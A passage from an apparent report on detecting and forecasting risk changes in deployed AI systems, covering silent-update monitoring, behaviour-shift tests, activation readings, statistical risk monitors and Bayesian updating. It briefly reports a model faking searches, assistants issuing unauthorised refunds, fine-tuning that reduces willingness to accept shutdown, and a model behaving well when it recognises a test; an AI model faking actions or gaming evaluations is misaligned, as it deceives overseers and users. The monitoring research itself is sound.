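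To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some on between 1 and 512 examples, removed weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They compared log-probability tracking with two alternatives, one that asks 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and one that compares the text of replies to 25 prompts. The AUC here is the chance that an altered model gets a higher test score than an unaltered one.

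| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of sampling every hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing text | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking's lead over the algebra questions in overall accuracy is uncertain because their confidence intervals overlap (0.86 to 0.96 and 0.80 to 0.94), but it is over a thousand times cheaper. It was also much better at finding small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions detected a change reliably only when about 6% were removed, and the text comparison only when about half were. All three methods had difficulty detecting fine-tuning that trains only a small adapter, which changes the model far less.

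The low cost allowed Chauvin and colleagues to monitor 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months in 2025. An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a particular model. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because the weights are public. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

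Nobody was available to confirm the changes, so Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the score was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average and also large in absolute terms. This strict threshold should keep false alarms rare, but it probably misses many small changes. The total includes two changes that appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model.

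Even so, forecasters can use the results as a rough base rate. Endpoints averaged 0.86 suspected changes a year, which implies about a 19% chance of at least one in a 90-day quarter if changes arrive at a steady rate. Rates varied widely by provider. Fireworks endpoints averaged 2.2 a year, while the 19 OpenAI endpoints had none in a combined 6.9 years of observation. The OpenAI endpoints included the dated model gpt-4o-2024-08-06, observed from June to December 2025.

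Most outsiders can't use the method on the model they care about, because it needs log-probabilities and most endpoints don't return them. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, 164 of 710 working endpoints (23%) did. In September 2025, OpenAI also began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocks one-token requests there. It did not add this requirement to its own interface. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the monitoring prompt and return stored values.

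An alarm also does not reveal its cause. One suspected change, at the provider Chutes, was probably a superficial edit to the tokenizer, since the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed. A provider could also alter a separate filter that blocks answers about weapons without triggering an alarm, because the probabilities that follow "x" would not change. An alarm is therefore a good reason to run a more expensive test of behaviour, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the whole deployed system is unchanged.

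### Whether behaviour has changed

Testers can then ask the old and new versions the same questions and count the bad answers from each. The difference between the counts is hard to interpret unless the tester knows how much the count varies when nothing has changed. Kaplan designed a test that measures this variation first.

The test has 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would accept more access or resources than its task needs, and 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each comes in six paraphrases. Another 35 questions are harmful requests from a standard benchmark. A separate language model classifies each answer as aligned or not, and Kaplan compares each answer with the other version's answer to the same question. Kaplan counts the paraphrases of a question as one question when calculating uncertainty, because they tend to get similar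 answers.

In the null test, every version answers all the questions twice. The version is the same both times, so any difference between the two samples is noise. Across 40 versions and settings, the samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points on the self-interest questions. The 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the models' own variability, and only 2% to 16% came from the classifier. A tester who wants more precision should therefore add questions before trying to improve the classifier, though halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions.

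Kaplan then measured how the test responds to changes of known strength. Kaplan further trained two open models on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share that were subtly harmful, and compared each resulting model with one trained only on the correct answers to isolate the effect of the harmful content.

One of the two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. The table shows the percentage-point change in its share of aligned answers to the self-interest questions, and its share of harmful answers to new medical questions.

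| Harmful share of training answers | Change in aligned answers, reasoning on | Change in aligned answers, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

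With reasoning on, the test detected no shift in self-interest until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave 30 points fewer aligned answers when 75% of the training answers were harmful. The change of 4.7 points at 25% is within the noise. Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, lost 19 points at 75% and 31 at 100%.

In another run at the 75% level, most of the measured shift disappeared when the model could reason briefly before answering. The shift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with up to 256 tokens of reasoning, roughly a few sentences. Less than 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer, so the model does not seem to have reasoned its way to bad answers and then covered them up. Kaplan suggests that training on answers without reasoning may have mainly changed the model's direct answers, or that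 reasoning gives its earlier safety training more influence, but the experiments don't show which explanation is right.

If a service always lets the model reason, the results with reasoning on are the better guide to what its users will get. But operators sometimes shorten reasoning or switch it off to save time and money, so the setting is a modifiable factor. Switching reasoning off lowers the share of aligned answers from about 95% to 57% for the model trained on 75% harmful answers, and from 97% to 88% for the model trained only on correct answers. A forecaster who had tested both models only with reasoning on would have had no reason to expect such different effects.

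When the test finds no shift, Kaplan reports how large a shift it could have missed. For the 75% model with reasoning on, that limit is 3 points in either direction for one training run and 4.3 points for a repeat run. These limits do not account for variation between servers, where readings of the same model differed by up to about 3 points.

Three percentage points, or 3,000 answers in 100,000, is a lot compared with the misbehaviour rates that developers measure in real use. GPT-5.4, for example, faked a search in about 35 of every 100,000 conversations. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. By the same arithmetic, the shop with the customer assistant would need about 118,000 conversations from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful refund promises from 20 to 40 per 100,000. It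 would need far fewer if it tested each version on handwritten refund disputes, as in the earlier example.

A single overall score can also miss a shift. In a preliminary run across seven kinds of behaviour, the model trained only on harmful answers scored 2.6 points lower overall than the unmodified model, a difference within the noise, but about 18 points lower on self-interest. A forecaster should therefore keep separate scores for each behaviour and each situation in which it occurs.

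Kaplan tested two small open models that had been changed by deliberate fine-tuning, and did not test any updates by a provider. AI judges also rated the questions as likely to come from a test rather than a user, with an average score of 6 out of 7. The questions that looked most like tests did not show more or less of a shift than the others. This is mildly reassuring, but it is little evidence about a model that deliberately behaves well when it recognises a test.

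### Readings of internal activations

Someone with access to a model's weights can look for a change before it appears in the model's answers. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Nghiem and colleagues, whose published code Kaplan used, look for the direction in these activations that separates replies showing a trait, such as power-seeking, from replies that don't. They then measure how far fine-tuning has moved the model along that direction.

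In the reasoning model, the power-seeking reading had made 20% of its full shift when a quarter of the training answers were harmful, 49% when half were, and 71% when three-quarters were. The model's behaviour with reasoning off had also made 71% of its full shift when three-quarters were harmful. Someone without access to the weights could therefore have learned much of this by testing the model with reasoning off.

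The readings are sensitive, but they also respond to harmless training. Training on correct medical advice shifted the power-seeking reading, and harmful content added a further shift about half as large. The correct advice did not make the model less aligned in its answers to the self-interest questions, so a developer who set an alarm on this reading alone would have stopped a harmless fine-tune. To interpret a reading, the developer also has to fine-tune a copy on matched harmless data. This is possible when the training data are known but hard when an update is unexplained. Readings for some traits can also differ between two training runs on the same data, by about 20% of the full shift.

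CANARY, another detector that Kaplan describes, looks for harmful content in fine-tuning data by tracking changes inside the model. According to its developer, the model's answers look unaffected when less than 7.5% of the data is harmful. Kaplan's own readings barely changed at 7.5% either, except for harmlessness, the noisiest trait. So internal monitoring can give an earlier warning than checking the model's answers, but it may still miss a small amount of harmful data.

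### Whether harm has become more likely

A change in how a system answers test questions matters to a forecast only if it affects what happens in real use. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) therefore proposes raising an alarm only when a measure of harm has risen by more than an agreed amount.

The operator first chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each case. For a shop, it could be 1 if the assistant gives a customer the wrong delivery date and 0 if it doesn't. The risk in a period is the average loss the system would have over all the cases of that period. The method tracks the running risk, which is the average of the risks since release:

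R̄ₜ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ) / t

The operator can't observe a rise in risk directly, so the method calculates a lower confidence bound, Lₜ, for the running risk and an upper confidence bound, U₀, for the baseline risk. It raises an alarm when Lₜ > U₀ + ε, where ε is the rise the operator will tolerate. A variant uses a percentage rise instead, which suits rare failures better.

Repeating an ordinary statistical test would cause too many false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the months are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence bounds that remain valid however often the operator looks. If the running risk never exceeds the limit, the chance of ever raising an alarm stays below a level the operator chose in advance, such as 5%.

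Their method needs people to find out the true loss in a sample of cases, which is slow and expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of human checks by adding an AI judge. In each period, the judge scores a large sample of cases and people check a small one. The estimated risk is

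R̂ = η·J + (H − η·J′)

where J is the judge's average loss on the large sample, H is the people's average on the small sample, and J′ is the judge's average on that same small sample. The weight η determines how heavily the estimate relies on the judge.

Suppose the judge reports wrong dates in 300 of 10,000 conversations (3.0%). Staff check another 500 conversations, chosen at random, and find wrong dates in 10 (2.0%), while the judge reports them in 14 of the same 500 (2.8%). The judge appears to overestimate by 0.8 points, so with η = 1 the estimate is 3.0 − 0.8 = 2.2%. If the judge usually agrees with the staff, this estimate has less random error than one based on the 500 checked conversations alone.

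The false-alarm guarantee does not depend on how accurate the judge is or what kind of change occurs. It does depend on how people collect the data:

- The loss must have fixed limits, such as 0 and 1.
- The baseline sample and each later sample must be independent random draws from the cases of their period.
- People must check at least some cases in every period.
- The operator must set η using only data from earlier periods.

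Random sampling is probably the easiest of these to get wrong. If staff mainly check the conversations that customers complain about, the small sample will contain too many failures, and the guarantee no longer holds. Independence also fails if many sampled conversations come from the same customer.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor can satisfy it and still miss real rises in harm. One cause is a small sample. With 10,000 baseline cases and a 2.5% chance of error, the simplest available bound adds 1.4 percentage points to the measured rate. That is 1,400 per 100,000, far more than the 20 wrongful refund promises per 100,000 in the shop's baseline. More refined bounds would be much tighter because they account for the low variability of rare failures, but the shop would still need very large samples or a separate monitor for refund disputes.

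Averaging since release also delays the alarm. Suppose the true risk is 2% for 11 months and then jumps to 8%, and the operator tolerates a rise of 1 point. After one month at the new rate, the average risk since release is only 2.5%. It passes the 3% limit in the third month, so even perfect measurement would not justify an alarm before then. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a way around this: start a new test in every period and raise an alarm when any test does. The operator then has to consider the average time between false alarms, because a false alarm becomes likely over a long enough period.

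A monitor can also measure the wrong thing. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent, meaning no monitoring signal showed the failure while it was happening. These incidents all eventually became public, and some predate chatbots, so the share isn't a base rate. The finding is still a reason to combine a risk monitor with complaints and occasional open-ended reading of conversations, which can reveal harms that nobody included in the loss.

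### A difference that may not have been an update

Someone who finds a clear change in a model's behaviour will be tempted to blame its provider. Liu (2026) blamed the provider in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* after two sets of experiments gave opposite results under the same model name.

Liu had GPT-4o judge the answers of an AI agent that could choose among 11 approaches to a task, such as reasoning step by step or using analogies. The agent gradually came to favour the approaches whose answers GPT-4o rated well. Liu measured how strongly practice on text tasks affected which approaches the agent later settled on for visual tasks. A score of 0 means no effect, and Liu counts anything above 0.5 as a strong effect. In May 2026, eight runs averaged 1.18, and none scored below 0.73. In June, eight runs with the same settings all scored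 exactly 0.

Both sets used gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a dated name that should always refer to the same version. Liu calls a silent update by OpenAI the "only plausible explanation". A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times, but the statistics can't identify its cause.

At least two other explanations are plausible. The requests went through api2d, a third-party relay that could have sent them to a different model. The software or the connection could also have failed in a way that produced zeros, since Liu excludes another GPT-4o result of exactly zero as a data artefact. On 27 June, new runs through a different relay, DMXAPI, again showed a strong effect, with averages of about 0.95 to 1.25. A permanent update by OpenAI would not explain the effect's return. Liu describes one set of these runs as a completed replication on the official interface, but writes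 elsewhere that nobody attempted one.

A few simple controls would have narrowed down the cause. Liu could have run the same procedure in both months on an open model with frozen weights. A collapse there too would have pointed to the software. Liu could also have sent identical requests through the proxy and directly to OpenAI on the same day to see whether the proxy was responsible. Tracking log-probabilities on OpenAI's own interface could have shown whether the model itself changed between May and June.

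Whatever the cause, if a business used the same proxy, its own deployed system may really have changed. The business would be right to revise its forecast, but how far and for how long depends on the cause. A faulty proxy affects only its customers and may be fixed within days, while a new version from OpenAI could affect everyone who uses that model name and might stay in place.

### What outsiders can find out

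Providers could resolve many of these doubts by publishing what they changed and when. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard rated how well nine providers and seven hosts (companies that serve other developers' models) do this. It scored providers out of 37 points on practices such as naming versions, listing changes, and linking safety evaluations to particular versions.

The nine providers averaged 16.4 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. Two providers had a lower possible maximum because they had no comparable chatbot, and adjusting for this raises the average to 45.0%. Six of the seven hosts met three of the four host-specific criteria, and Fireworks met two. One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the providers independently, so small differences between companies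 mean little.

The individual answers are more useful to a forecaster than the totals. Eight of the nine providers publish a list of changes, but these lists cover new models and prices better than changes in the behaviour of existing models. Only two providers mark which changes are relevant to safety. None of the seven providers that also run a chatbot disclose which dated version it is using. An outsider who finds no change listed therefore learns very little about whether behaviour changed.

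None of the nine providers let outsiders match the model being served to its safety evaluation, although the evaluations are often extensive. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives safety scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while OpenAI's interface offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report does not specify which dated version produced the scores. Anthropic comes closest because it names the fixed version it evaluated, but outsiders cannot check that the weights, instructions and filters behind that name are the ones Anthropic tested.

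Someone who tests a model at one host in March and at another in June may mistake a difference between the hosts for a change in the model. Azure, for example, applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own interface does not. Hosts may also run the same model at different numerical precisions, and Together AI is the only one of the seven hosts to state the precision it uses for each model.

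Outside testing could fill some of the gaps, but six of the nine providers have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that might cover it. It is technically possible to identify deployments more precisely. Replicate, one of the hosts, labels each deployment with a hash, a code calculated from its contents, and keeps older deployments available. An evaluator who records the hash can later confirm that a deployment is identical to the one tested. The evaluator would still need other evidence about any filter or routing rule outside the deployment, because the hash doesn't cover it.

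## Adjusting the estimate when change is observed

After measuring a change, an operator must decide how far to move the forecast. Bayesian updating weights the old and new evidence by how much there is of each, and the operator can discount the old evidence when the system has changed. Using only the newest failure rate would discard the tests made before release, and averaging all the results may dilute evidence of a real change.

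### Updating a failure rate

The usual method for rare failures treats the failure rate λ as uncertain and describes the uncertainty with a gamma distribution, a curve over positive numbers with two settings, α and β. It helps to think of these as α failures in β conversations, with α/β as the estimated rate. If failures occur independently at a steady rate, their number in n conversations follows a Poisson distribution. After y failures in n new conversations, the update is simple addition:

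Gamma(α, β) becomes Gamma(α + y, β + n)

new estimate = (α + y) / (β + n)

In an invented example, an assistant failed in 4 of 200,000 representative conversations before release, or 20 per million. The supplier then updated the model, and the operator found 9 failures in the next 150,000 conversations, or 60 per million. Adding everything together gives 13 failures in 350,000 conversations, or about 37 per million. (This assumes that the operator had no other evidence before the first test.)

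Full pooling makes sense only if the update left the failure rate alone. A method called the power prior gives the old evidence a weight a between 0 and 1. *On the normalized power prior* (2020) sets out the version for counts, in which s old failures in N conversations count as a·s failures in a·N conversations:

estimate = (a·s + y) / (a·N + n)

| Weight of old evidence | Evidence after weighting | Failures per million | 95% range |
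| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (pool everything) | 13 in 350,000 | 37 | 20 to 60 |
| ¼ | 10 in 200,000 | 50 | 24 to 85 |
| 0 (new data only) | 9 in 150,000 | 60 | 27 to 105 |

Discounting raises the estimate here because the new rate is higher than the old one. It also widens the range, because the operator is relying on less evidence. The three ranges overlap heavily, so the choice of weight matters less than the small number of failures.

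### Choosing how much old evidence to keep

*The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) derives the best weight to give old data for prediction. The best weight is 1 if the old and new data are fully compatible, but if they disagree by a fixed amount, it falls as the old dataset grows, eventually in inverse proportion to its size. Doubling a large set of old tests then halves the weight of each test, so the old evidence as a whole counts for no more than before. This keeps a huge set of pre-release tests from overwhelming a modest sample taken after an update.

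The operator doesn't know the true disagreement, however, and estimating the weight from the data has a drawback. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proves for a broad class of models that with enough data the estimated weight approaches 0 if the datasets differ at all, but does not approach 1 if they agree. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) likewise concludes that the method can discount the historical data completely but cannot pool it completely with the new data. An operator who used this method after a harmless update would discard some good evidence.

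Rare failures also provide too little data to estimate the weight well. In the invented example, the new count is only about 1.6 times as probable with a weight of ¼ as with full pooling. The operator would do better to choose the weight based on what changed, before looking at the new failures. A weight near 1 suits a change to the product's colours, and a weight near 0 suits replaced model weights. A revised prompt falls somewhere between, and reporting the estimate at two or three values of the weight is sensible.

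After several updates, each version can have its own weight. *hdbayes* (2025) describes a software package that does this kind of analysis and can discount each old dataset separately. Suppose the assistant gets another update and then fails in 2 of 40,000 conversations. With a weight of ½ for the previous version and ⅒ for the original, the operator would have 6.9 weighted failures in 135,000 weighted conversations, or 51 per million.

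### Adding a judgement about the factors

Reviewers may expect a change to raise the risk before any failures have occurred. One way to include their ratings is to shift the baseline's log-odds. The odds of a failure with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. If factor k has rating xₖ and each step on its scale has an effect bₖ, then

log-odds now = log-odds at release + Σₖ bₖ · (xₖ now − xₖ at release)

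The sum includes only changes in the ratings, because the baseline already includes the effect of each factor as it was at release. Suppose the rating for tool access rises from 0 to 2 and each step adds 0.35 to the log-odds. The log-odds rise by 0.7, which roughly doubles the odds, so a rate of 20 per million becomes about 40.

For rare failures, adding a constant to the log-odds is practically the same as multiplying the rate. For common failures, adjusting the log-odds is safer, because doubling a failure rate of 60% would give an impossible 120%, whereas doubling its odds gives 75%.

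Like multipliers, the values of bₖ should come from measurements where possible, such as tests of the same assistant with and without the tool.

Suppose the update in the invented example also gave the assistant new tools, and a reviewer judged in advance that these would double the failure rate. To double the old rate without adding evidence, the operator keeps the number of old failures and halves the number of old conversations. At a weight of ¼, the old evidence then counts as 1 failure in 25,000 conversations instead of 1 in 50,000. Adding the 9 new failures in 150,000 conversations gives 10 in 175,000, or 57 per million instead of 50. With full weight on the old evidence, the estimate rises from 37 to 52 per million. With no weight on the old evidence, the estimate stays the same, because the reviewer's judgement adjusts only that evidence.

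The table shows how quickly new data outweigh the judgement if failures continue at 60 per million.

| New conversations | Weight ¼, no judgement | Weight ¼, rate doubled | Weight 1, no judgement | Weight 1, rate doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 40 | 53 | 28 | 47 |
| 150,000 | 50 | 57 | 37 | 52 |
| 600,000 | 57 | 59 | 50 | 57 |
| 1,500,000 | 59 | 60 | 55 | 59 |

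At a weight of ¼, the judgement raises the estimate by less than 5% after about 475,000 new conversations, compared with 1.9 million at full weight. The effect of a mistaken judgement also shrinks as conversations accumulate. If the new tools had made no difference and the operator had found only 3 failures in 150,000 conversations, the estimate at a weight of ¼ would be 23 per million instead of the 20 per million observed. The reviewer's opinion therefore matters most in the first days after a change, when there is little new data.

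### Counting an incident twice

Suppose one of the nine failures was an unauthorised refund, and the reviewer raised the rating for tool access because of it. The refund would then raise the estimate twice, once as a failure and once through the factor. The result would still be 57 per million, but the increase from 50 to 57 would come from evidence the operator had already used.

Reviewers can avoid this by rating the factors before they see the period's failures, or by basing the ratings on other facts, such as what the tool can do. An incident can still justify a further adjustment if it reveals something about the future. For example, staff investigating the refund might learn that twice as many customers will have access to the tool next month, an increase not yet reflected in the data.

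### Reacting to noise

Small counts vary a lot even when nothing has changed. At a steady 20 failures per million, a month with 150,000 conversations has 3 failures on average, but about 8% of months will have 6 or more. Over a year, the chance that the rate appears to double in at least one month is about 65%. An operator who discards the old evidence whenever a month looks bad will make the estimate noisier, because the noisiest months will then count the most. A documented change to the system is a much better reason to discount old evidence.

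Even the nine failures in the invented example are weaker evidence of a change than they seem. If the failure rate had stayed the same and the 13 failures had fallen at random among the 350,000 conversations, nine or more would have landed in the last 150,000 about one time in twenty.

### Mistaking a return to the average for improvement

People usually intervene after an unusually bad month, and the next month is likely to be better anyway, so even useless safeguards look effective.

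Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, a paper about AI agents in finance, suggests estimating the effectiveness of a safeguard as

κ = 1 − (incidents after) / (incidents before)

If unauthorised actions fall from 100 a year to 20 after a human approval step is added, then κ is 0.8, meaning that the step removed 80% of the risk. The formula does not correct for why someone introduced the safeguard when they did.

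Suppose a company runs 100 assistants, each with a true rate of 20 failures per million conversations and 150,000 conversations a month. In a given month, about eight of them will have six or more failures by chance, and these eight will average 6.6. The company adds a filter to them that does nothing. The next month they average 3 failures, as they would have without the filter, and κ comes out at about 0.55. Adding the filter to only a random half of these eight would reveal the mistake, because the other half would improve about as much.

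The formula also needs a correction for exposure. If incidents fell from 100 to 20 while use of the system halved, the incident rate would fall by only 60%.

### Treating copies of one model as independent

The gamma-Poisson update assumes that each failure is a separate event. If the nine failures instead came from three customers who each hit the same fault three times, a rough correction is to divide both the failures and the conversations by three, which gives 3 failures in 50,000 conversations. The observed rate is still 60 per million, but the new evidence counts for less, so with the old evidence weighted at ¼, the estimate falls from 50 to 40 per million.

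Dependence is an even bigger problem when many businesses use the same model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new version has a serious fault, and that the fault would cause an incident at each of 50 businesses. The expected number of incidents is five, the same as if each business faced a separate 10% risk, but with the shared model the number will be either 0 or 50. Fifty businesses without an incident would therefore provide little more evidence of safety than one.

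### Estimating a state that nobody can see

The discussion so far covers cases where the operator knows when the system changed. But providers can update a system without telling the operator, and users can gradually change what they ask for, so some methods treat the level of risk as a hidden state that may change at any time.

Take the invented assistant again, but suppose it is always in either a normal state, with 20 failures per million, or a bad state, with 60. Each month, a normal assistant has a 5% chance of turning bad, and a bad one has a 20% chance of being repaired. Last month the operator put the probability of the bad state at 10%. The estimate for this month takes two steps:

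1. Predict. The probability of the bad state is now 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 12.5%.
2. Update. The operator sees 9 failures in 150,000 conversations. This is about 49 times as probable in the bad state, where the average is 9, as in the normal state, where it is 3. The probability of the bad state rises to 87%.

The estimated failure rate this month is therefore 55 per million. The forecast for next month is lower, at 48, because someone may repair the fault. A plain gamma-Poisson update does not include a possible repair unless the operator adds it by hand. However, both figures depend on the two rates and the chances of switching between them, all of which an operator with little history will have to guess.

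### Dixon's belief states

The update step requires knowing how probable the evidence would be in each state. That is easy for a count of failures and very hard for a pile of emails, complaints and tool logs. Dixon asks a language model to read the evidence and give a probability for each state, then combines its answer with the prediction. With two states, the combination is another sum of log-odds:

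log-odds now = log-odds predicted + η · log-odds from the language model

The setting η controls how much the language model's answer changes the estimate, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full effect). If the predicted probability of the bad state is 10% and the language model's answer is 80%, the new probability is 31% with η = 1 and 18% with η = ½.

Combining the language model's answer with the prediction lets the estimate use written evidence, but it can also count the same information twice. Suppose the prediction is 10% and the evidence contains nothing new. The language model also answers 10%, because its answer already reflects how uncommon the bad state is. The estimate should stay at 10%, but with η = ½ the formula lowers it to under 4%, because only an answer of 50% leaves the prediction unchanged. To avoid this, an operator would have to ask the language model how strongly the evidence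 favours each state, or remove the model's starting assumption about how common the bad state is before combining the numbers.

Dixon tested the method on the state of the stock market, using share prices from 2021 to 2025, rather than on the behaviour of an AI system. The four hidden states ranged from "risk-on", when investors are confident, to "crisis". The estimates moved in plausible ways around events such as the tariff disputes of spring 2025. However, the paper defines a calibration score but does not report a result for it. The "true" states that the score would use are also defined by rules of thumb based on market movements.

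The companion paper, *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026), reports that the crisis state kept a high probability while market outcomes were fairly benign. One suggested reason is that the label absorbed several kinds of uncertainty, from recession fears to interest-rate swings. If an operator had only two states, "safe" and "misaligned", a service outage or a rush of odd requests could raise the probability of misalignment in the same way. Better calibration of the language model would not fix this, because the problem is in the states themselves.

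Dixon also proposes a single risk score, called Belief-at-Risk, which multiplies three quantities: how spread out the probabilities are across the states, one plus the size of the latest change in those probabilities, and the average loss on the worst days. The score is a poor measure of expected harm. If the method gave a crisis a probability of 1, the spread would be zero, and so would the score, however large the losses. Multiplying the probability of each state by the harm expected in it gives a better forecast of harm.

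### CENTRY

Banerjee and Raju's CENTRY extends the hidden-state idea by estimating sets of numbers that can take any value, rather than choosing between a few named states. One set, the fast state, represents how the current interaction between the system and its surroundings is going. Three other sets, the slow states, represent risk from the system's data, hardware and model. A user who changes the subject should mainly affect the fast state, while an unreliable source of documents should gradually shift the slow state for data.

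In the simplest version, each state keeps a fixed fraction of its previous value at every step and adds random noise. If a state keeps half of its value, its correlation with the starting point falls below 1% within seven steps. If it keeps 99%, this takes about 460 steps. CENTRY relies on such a difference in speed to separate temporary oddities from lasting changes, and Banerjee and Raju say that users should measure the difference for their own system instead of assuming it.

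CENTRY repeats a cycle for each interaction:

1. **Predict.** It computes a probability for each possible next request and reply.
2. **Surprise.** It measures how unexpected the actual interaction was, as −log(p), where p is the probability it had predicted.
3. **Explain.** It revises the fast and slow states to account for the interaction, then converts each slow state to a risk rating between 0 and 1. If a rating is above its limit, a rule selects an intervention, such as removing a data source or requiring human approval.
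4. **Learn.** It adjusts the predictive model and the rule for choosing interventions.

Surprise alone does not determine the risk rating, since an unusual reply may be harmless and a harmful one may be routine.

CENTRY can learn to connect the slow states to real causes from past cases in which investigators established why a system misbehaved. New cases stay provisional until further evidence supports the explanation. This sensibly guards against double counting, because otherwise the method's own guesses could be counted as confirmed facts, and its confidence in them could rise each time it repeated them.

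In the worked example, an assistant confidently tells a clinician, without a source, that two medicines need no special monitoring when taken together. The predicted probability of such a reply was 4%, so the surprise is 3.2, above the example's threshold of 2.5. The data risk rating is 0.977, above the limit of 0.3. CENTRY disables a doubtful document source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant answers confidently. The predicted data risk rating then falls to 0.02, and the assistant later answers the same question cautiously.

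These figures are assumptions, and they illustrate the earlier warnings about noise and returns to the average. A reply with a 4% probability should appear about once in 25 such questions, even if nothing is wrong. The predicted probability of a cautious answer was 96% before the intervention and 96.1% after it, so a return to caution was likely whether or not the intervention worked.

### What the proofs require

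Banerjee and Raju state 28 theorems about CENTRY, each with its own conditions. According to one, if CENTRY keeps the estimated chance of exceeding each risk limit low enough, all the limits will hold over a coming period with a chosen probability. The proof adds up the permitted chances of failure. If these are divided equally, being 95% sure that three components will stay within their limits for 30 days requires the chance of a breach to be below 0.056% for each component on each day. The theorem assumes that CENTRY can estimate such small probabilities accurately, or at least that users know how far it might underestimate them, which is most of the original forecasting problem.

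Another theorem covers poor starting estimates. Under certain stability conditions, the gap between estimates that start from two different baselines shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step. If each step leaves at most 90% of the gap, less than a tenth of it remains after 22 steps. This would reassure anyone unsure of a baseline, but the conditions may fail in unstable or highly nonlinear systems.

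CENTRY can attribute a change to the right component only if data, hardware and model problems affect the system's behaviour differently. In the simplest case, distinguishing two possible causes with 95% confidence takes about 160 independent observations if the change is half as large as the noise in a single observation. Banerjee and Raju warn that successive interactions are often dependent, so the real number could be much higher. This version of CENTRY has no separate slow states for prompts, tools and users, although its design allows for more components. It could therefore attribute a change in prompts, tools or users to the data or the model.

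CENTRY still lacks an experimental test on a large AI system. A good first test, which Banerjee and Raju propose, is to damage one component deliberately, for example by degrading the data, and check whether that component's rating rises while the others stay about the same. They also recommend comparing the full method against no intervention and against other rules for intervening. For forecasting, the comparison should include a gamma-Poisson update, because it needs only two counts and a discount. Until CENTRY outperforms this simpler method, an operator has no evidence that the added complexity improves forecasts.

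### The updating of clinical prediction models

Medicine has faced the same problem for longer. A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's risk from facts such as age and blood pressure, and it can go out of date as treatments and patients change. BioMed Central's *Dynamic prediction models* gives the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of death soon after heart surgery. Its developers used data from 1995, and it has since become less accurate. QRISK3, which predicts heart disease and stroke over ten years, uses patient records from 1998 to 2016, a period when many more people began taking statins and a ban on smoking in public places took effect.

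The article describes a review of methods for keeping such models current, including model updating, Bayesian updating and models whose coefficients vary over time. The simplest repair to the log-odds formula above would change only the baseline. If a model predicts that 5% of patients will die and 2.5% do, lowering everyone's log-odds by about 0.72 roughly corrects the average. This keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk, so it improves calibration without affecting discrimination. If a new treatment helps only older patients, the effect of age has to change as well.

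These methods have a firmer basis than CENTRY or Dixon's belief states because hospitals can compare predictions with recorded deaths and illnesses. But a BioMed Central article reports that people seldom use them, partly because it is unclear how to validate a model that keeps changing. A test of one version may not apply to the next. The article proposes treating a dynamic model as a system that produces models and testing the updating procedure.

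An AI operator could test whether its adjustments improve accuracy by fixing the updating rule in advance and scoring a year of its revised monthly forecasts against the unrevised baseline and the no-change forecast. If the revised forecasts had larger errors, the adjustments would be reducing accuracy, even if each one had seemed reasonable at the time.

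## Forecasting a planned change by replaying recorded use

An operator who waits for failures before revising a forecast has already exposed users to whatever caused them. The operator can instead test a planned change on records of past use before releasing it. Deployment simulation gives a new model real past conversations and counts how often it misbehaves. AGENT-RISK works out how much an AI agent's logs can reveal about a proposed change, such as a stricter safety rule. Both aim to measure how far a particular change will move a failure rate, which reviewers would otherwise have to guess.

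### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues developed the method at OpenAI. It has five steps:

1. **Sample.** Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
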